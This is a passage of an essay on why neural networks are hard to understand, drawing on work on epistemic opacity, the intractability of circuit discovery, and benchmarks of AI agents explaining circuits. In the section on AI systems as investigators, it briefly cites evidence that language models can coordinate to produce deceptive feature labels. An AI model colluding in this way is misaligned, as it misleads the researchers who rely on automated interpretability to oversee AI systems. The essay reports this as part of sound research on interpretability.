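- It would use shortcuts that are sometimes wrong, because exact methods take too long. Even a computer that tested one combination of true and false beliefs in the time light takes to cross a proton could not have checked 138 independent beliefs for consistency since the Big Bang. To test a program that uses shortcuts, someone has to decide how often it may be wrong and in which situations, and nobody has a clear definition of the situations that matter.

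Studies at the time found about one mistake in every 100 statements of a program, even after proper testing. At that rate, a program of a billion statements would contain 10 million mistakes. Cherniak concluded that people might have the right program for the mind but be unable to show that it was right.

Much of this argument applies to today's networks. The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, ten times Cherniak's estimate for a person. Training also produces interconnected and improvised solutions, and Cherniak expected neural networks to make the problem worse. Deciding which mistakes are acceptable in a task such as conversation is as hard as ever.

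The figure for mistakes comes from studies of people writing code by hand, so it does not apply to neural networks. Nobody writes a network's weights, so no single weight can be a coding mistake. Branching applies only partly. A transformer goes through the same series of calculations whatever the text, so it has no branches to trace. But a unit that turns negative totals into zero is either on or off, and 30 such units have more than a billion possible combinations of on and off.

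Checking has also improved. Parnas had seen formal proofs of correctness only for programs of under 500 lines. A computer has since checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude. Length is therefore no longer a barrier when we can state exactly what has to be true, but there is no such statement for "answers questions sensibly".

Cherniak's argument counts against a complete and verified account of a mind, but a functional analysis of one capacity needs much less. He expected that people could grasp some of the overall plan of the mind's program, as well as small parts that separate cleanly from the rest.

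### Following every step

A language model with eight billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. A person doing one multiplication per second without sleeping would need about 250 years to compute one token.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. For a computation, these are the steps that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for the person ever to know them all. Humphreys holds that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand the computations in most computer simulations.

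Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it is unclear which steps are relevant. If each step is large, such as computing the state of the climate at a given time, a scientist can inspect every result, and the simulation is not opaque. If each step is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its results arise.

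Beisbart's definition suits neural networks better, because a person can follow every step without grasping the organisation. Someone who spent 250 years doing the multiplications could verify that the model's answer is "Paris" and still have no idea why it gives that answer. Humphreys quotes a similar remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that if a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it produced.

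A person can also grasp a system's organisation without following every step. Someone who knows that Nanda and colleagues' network adds by rotation can explain its answers without looking at its weights. Discovering this made the network much less opaque on Beisbart's definition, but no less opaque if every multiplication counts as a relevant step.

The philosopher Greif quotes Humphreys's description of transparency as the "ability to decompose the process between model inputs and outputs into modular steps". By this standard, a successful functional decomposition makes a process transparent. Alvarado argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021) that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the investigator's limitations. A computation with no simpler description would be an example.

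### How hard it is to search

Someone has to find a system's organisation before anyone can understand it. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) studied an idealised version of this search. Their imaginary scientist has an error-free list of what a system does in various situations and looks for a function or an algorithm that fits the list. The explanation must be of a kind the scientist considers possible and short enough to publish.

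Rich and colleagues proved that this problem is intractable for some of the languages a scientist might use to write explanations. A problem is intractable if no method can solve every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the case, such as its square or cube. With 100 observations, a method whose steps grow as the cube needs a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second would finish in a thousandth of a second. A method whose steps double with each observation needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take the same computer 40 trillion years.

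Finding an explanation is intractable even if it only has to fit half of the observations, even if the scientist knows the system's general architecture, and even if the system has only a few internal states and follows simple rules. If explanations can be any length, then for some languages no method is guaranteed to find one, however long it runs.

Once someone proposes an explanation, a computer can check it against the observations fairly quickly. Rich and colleagues conclude that no fixed procedure can replace scientific judgement and scientists should try many approaches.

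Their imaginary scientist sees only behaviour, whereas researchers can look inside a neural network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, therefore examined the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are also components of transformers. Some of their results, for a single input or a fixed list of inputs, are:

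| What the researcher wants to find | Exact answer | Near-best answer |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest set of units that gives the same answer on its own | Intractable | Intractable |
| The smallest set whose removal changes the answer | Intractable | Intractable |
| The smallest set that produces another input's answer when its activations are copied in | Intractable | Intractable |
| The smallest set that shares a unit with every working circuit | Intractable | Intractable |
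| A working circuit of limited size with no superfluous units | Intractable | Unknown |
| Units that are active for one group of inputs and not for another | Tractable | Not needed |
| A working circuit with at least one unit known to be essential | Tractable | Not needed |

Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee a near-best answer to the first four problems, whether that means a set with at most a fixed number of units more than the smallest, or one within a percentage of the smallest that the researcher chooses. Nor can a fast method guarantee being right with high probability or in nearly all cases. The problems remain intractable even in networks with few layers.

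Researchers often find circuits anyway, and the last row of the table suggests why. The 512 MLP units in Nanda and colleagues' network form about 10¹⁵⁴ different sets, too many to try. But a researcher can switch off the units one after another until the answer changes. If it first changes at the fourth unit, then units 4 to 512 form a working circuit, and unit 4 is essential to it. This takes at most 512 tests, though many of the other 508 units may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues think that Conmy and colleagues' 2023 automated search, which removes components one at a time, succeeds because it solves this easier problem. That would also explain why the circuits it finds can contain parts that do nothing.

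Finding the smallest circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this partly explains why a circuit can pass every test on one set of examples and fail on another.

These worst-case results mean that no fast method works for every network, including networks contrived to be difficult, but a particular network may be easy. For instance, determining whether some choice of true and false values makes a long logical formula true is intractable in general, yet existing programs do it reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues proved that several of the circuit problems can be efficiently translated into this one, so researchers can use the same programs on them. Other problems become manageable if one quantity is small. For example, checking whether a behaviour survives the loss of any combination of 10 suspect units takes at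 most 1,024 tests.

Trained networks may also have an orderly structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because existing search methods give mixed results. Those results are a reason for caution, but they may also be due to poor methods. The modular addition network and the networks trained with few connections show that some trained networks have circuits that people can find.

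Intractability limits machines as well as people. If each extra unit doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more units in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A more capable investigator, human or artificial, therefore succeeds mainly by making better guesses about where to look.

### Parts without names

Good guesses about how a system works depend on having the right concepts. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that when researchers search for a circuit that carries out a given algorithm, they cannot find one for an algorithm nobody has specified. For example, no designer had asked the can-collecting robot to leave a can as a marker, and observers recognised this trick only by watching the robot.

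The names available to researchers may not fit what a component does. Earlier researchers called one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested the head on 150 other examples in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head may have one function that happens to make it attend most to the previous token in some texts, or it may have several functions. Either way, someone who trusted the name would often be wrong about what the head attends to.

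When no existing word describes what a part does, researchers can easily coin one, use a phrase such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", or give a formula, as Nanda and colleagues did for most of their network's MLP units. Cummins's definition of a function requires a statement of what a part can do and how this contributes to the whole, but the statement does not have to be a familiar word.

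Lacking a concept is a more serious problem, because an investigator may then see no pattern at all. To a person who had never heard of prime numbers, a feature that was active for 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 might look random. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort the features of language models into categories, including one for those whose examples have no coherent pattern. An investigator may put a feature in this category because it has no pattern or because the investigator has no concept for it.

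Researchers can partly separate these possibilities without having the concept. If a computer finds a short rule that correctly predicts when the feature will be active on new inputs, the feature follows a pattern. Researchers can also test whether two parts do the same job without knowing what that job is. Haklay and colleagues swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's output changes. If it hardly changes, the heads probably do the same job.

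They used this test to score different ways of grouping heads on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, groups proposed by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts' groups therefore reflect real similarities, though only weakly in some circuits. An unnamed part can thus have a known place in a decomposition, but its contribution remains unexplained until someone can describe it, in words or otherwise.

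### Leaving things out and sharing the work

Even when researchers have found and described the parts, there may be too many to think about at once. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen note that if people can hold only about seven items in working memory, this limits how complex their inferences can be and therefore what they can understand.

One reply is that understanding does not require every detail. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotations has more than seven parts, but a person can remember it as three steps: find the opening mark, tell whether it is single or double, and copy the answer to the end. As Beisbart points out, Humphreys also accepts that leaving out details can increase understanding.

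This reply works well when the omitted details matter little to the question. It is less helpful when thousands of small influences all matter, or when someone wants to rule out a rare failure. For example, the three steps explain how the network normally closes a quotation, but not what happens when an unusual text activates a connection the circuit leaves out.

Another reply is that a group can understand what no individual can. Cherniak mentions a 15,000-page proof in group theory, most of it produced by hand. Mathematicians can divide up such a proof because one of them can use another's theorem without following its proof. People could also divide up the work of labelling features. At five minutes per feature, labelling Haiku's 30 million features would take 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,250 people.

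Dividing the work among many people helps much more with the number of features than with explaining how they interact. A thousand specialists can combine what they know only if each can give the others a short statement of what their part does. This is easy if the system is nearly decomposable. But if each feature's effect depends on thousands of features that other people are studying, the group may have a label for every feature and still be unable to explain any of the system's answers.

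### AI systems as investigators

Researchers now use language models for much of the labelling. Kim and colleagues write that a sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that researchers often inspect only about a hundred of them by hand. For the rest, one language model reads text that activates a feature and writes a label, and another grades the label.

Kim and colleagues object that this process is circular, because there is no correct label to compare with and a mistake shared by both models could go unnoticed. They also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. Their own system compares labels from three models and scores from three grading methods, and suggests which features a person should examine. They admit that the models may agree because they share a bias.

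Newer systems run experiments as well. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that proposes a label, tests it on matched pairs of prompts and revises it after failures. Mean accuracy was over 75% for neurons that the system discovered itself. Barez and colleagues report that automation has spread from labelling single features to explaining whole circuits.

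In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents explain circuits. They used 84 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known program, so the correct explanations were available. An agent received a circuit and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It then examined each component, proposed a function for it and tested the proposal.

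The agents' best scores were 79% for assigning components to one of five general roles and 83% for describing the network's task. The 79% is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 163 components had the same role, so an agent that always chose that role would have scored 44%. When the agents had to describe each component in their own words, the best score was 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models' proposals usually fitted what they had observed, but the models were weaker at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which designed weaker tests. When Claude Code, a general coding agent, worked without the prescribed procedure, it intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In the others it relied on observation or guessed from the examples.

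Khan and colleagues also tried the agents on a 10-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had best described the small transformers' tasks, explained only 1 correctly and got 7 wrong, often because it mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. Good results on built networks may not carry over to ordinary ones.

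Haklay and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 repeat human researchers' analyses of six circuits. Its results were fairly close to theirs but usually not identical. However, for one of the published analyses, Claude could list the heads and their functions without doing any experiments. Its accuracy on that circuit fell sharply when the team heavily scrambled the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone. The human analyses are also an imperfect standard, since the misleading name "previous-token head" came from one of them.

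Newer models will probably score higher than these, but that would show only that their explanations are more often correct. People might still be unable to follow them.

### Explanations that only a machine can follow

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen see no fundamental reason why understanding must belong to an unaided person. They judge understanding by correct inference, not a feeling of insight, so a person and a computer can together understand a system that the person could not understand alone. The philosopher Paul Teller took a similar view of the four-colour theorem, whose proof required a computer to check more than a thousand cases. According to Beisbart, Teller held that the mathematicians surveyed all the cases with the computer's help.

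A person who needs a computer to answer questions about a system can plausibly still understand it, if the computer does calculations within an explanation she grasps. An engineer who knows how forces act in a bridge still understands the bridge if she uses a computer to add them up. But as a general test of understanding, answering questions with a computer's help is too easy to pass. Anyone with a copy of Haiku's weights and enough computing power could ablate any unit and see what happens, and could use the computer to answer almost any question about what would happen if the network were different. Yet before Ameisen and colleagues traced the two paths, one for the sum's size and one for its last digit, nobody with such a copy could have explained how Haiku adds 36 and 59.

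The person therefore has to make some of the inferences. Someone who knows about the two paths can work out, without running the model, that damage to the last-digit path should leave the answer roughly the right size. Someone who can only pass questions to a computer and read out its replies may get accurate predictions without understanding why they are right.

An AI system might one day find a correct decomposition of a network into 50,000 interacting parts that no person could follow. If the decomposition passed every test, people would have good reason to believe that the network has those parts, and could use the AI system to predict or repair the network's behaviour. The decomposition would be an explanation, but people would not understand the network from it. Similarly, someone who knows only that a computer has accepted a proof has good reason to believe the theorem, but does not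 know why it is true.

Rich and colleagues' results suggest a better division of work, in which machines search for explanations and people check them, since explanations can be hard to find but quick to check. This would work well for addition by rotation, which took a lot of work to find but needs only school trigonometry to follow. It would not work for the 50,000 parts, which may be quick for a computer to check but not for a person.

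Humphreys distinguishes science that people and machines do together from science that machines do alone. In joint work, the methods and results have to suit both. People who want to understand AI systems can therefore ask for a simpler account along with the full one, even if the simpler one is less exact. A fair test of the simpler account is whether it helps readers predict the effect of a change to the network. If it doesn't, it hasn't explained the network to them, even if all of it is true.
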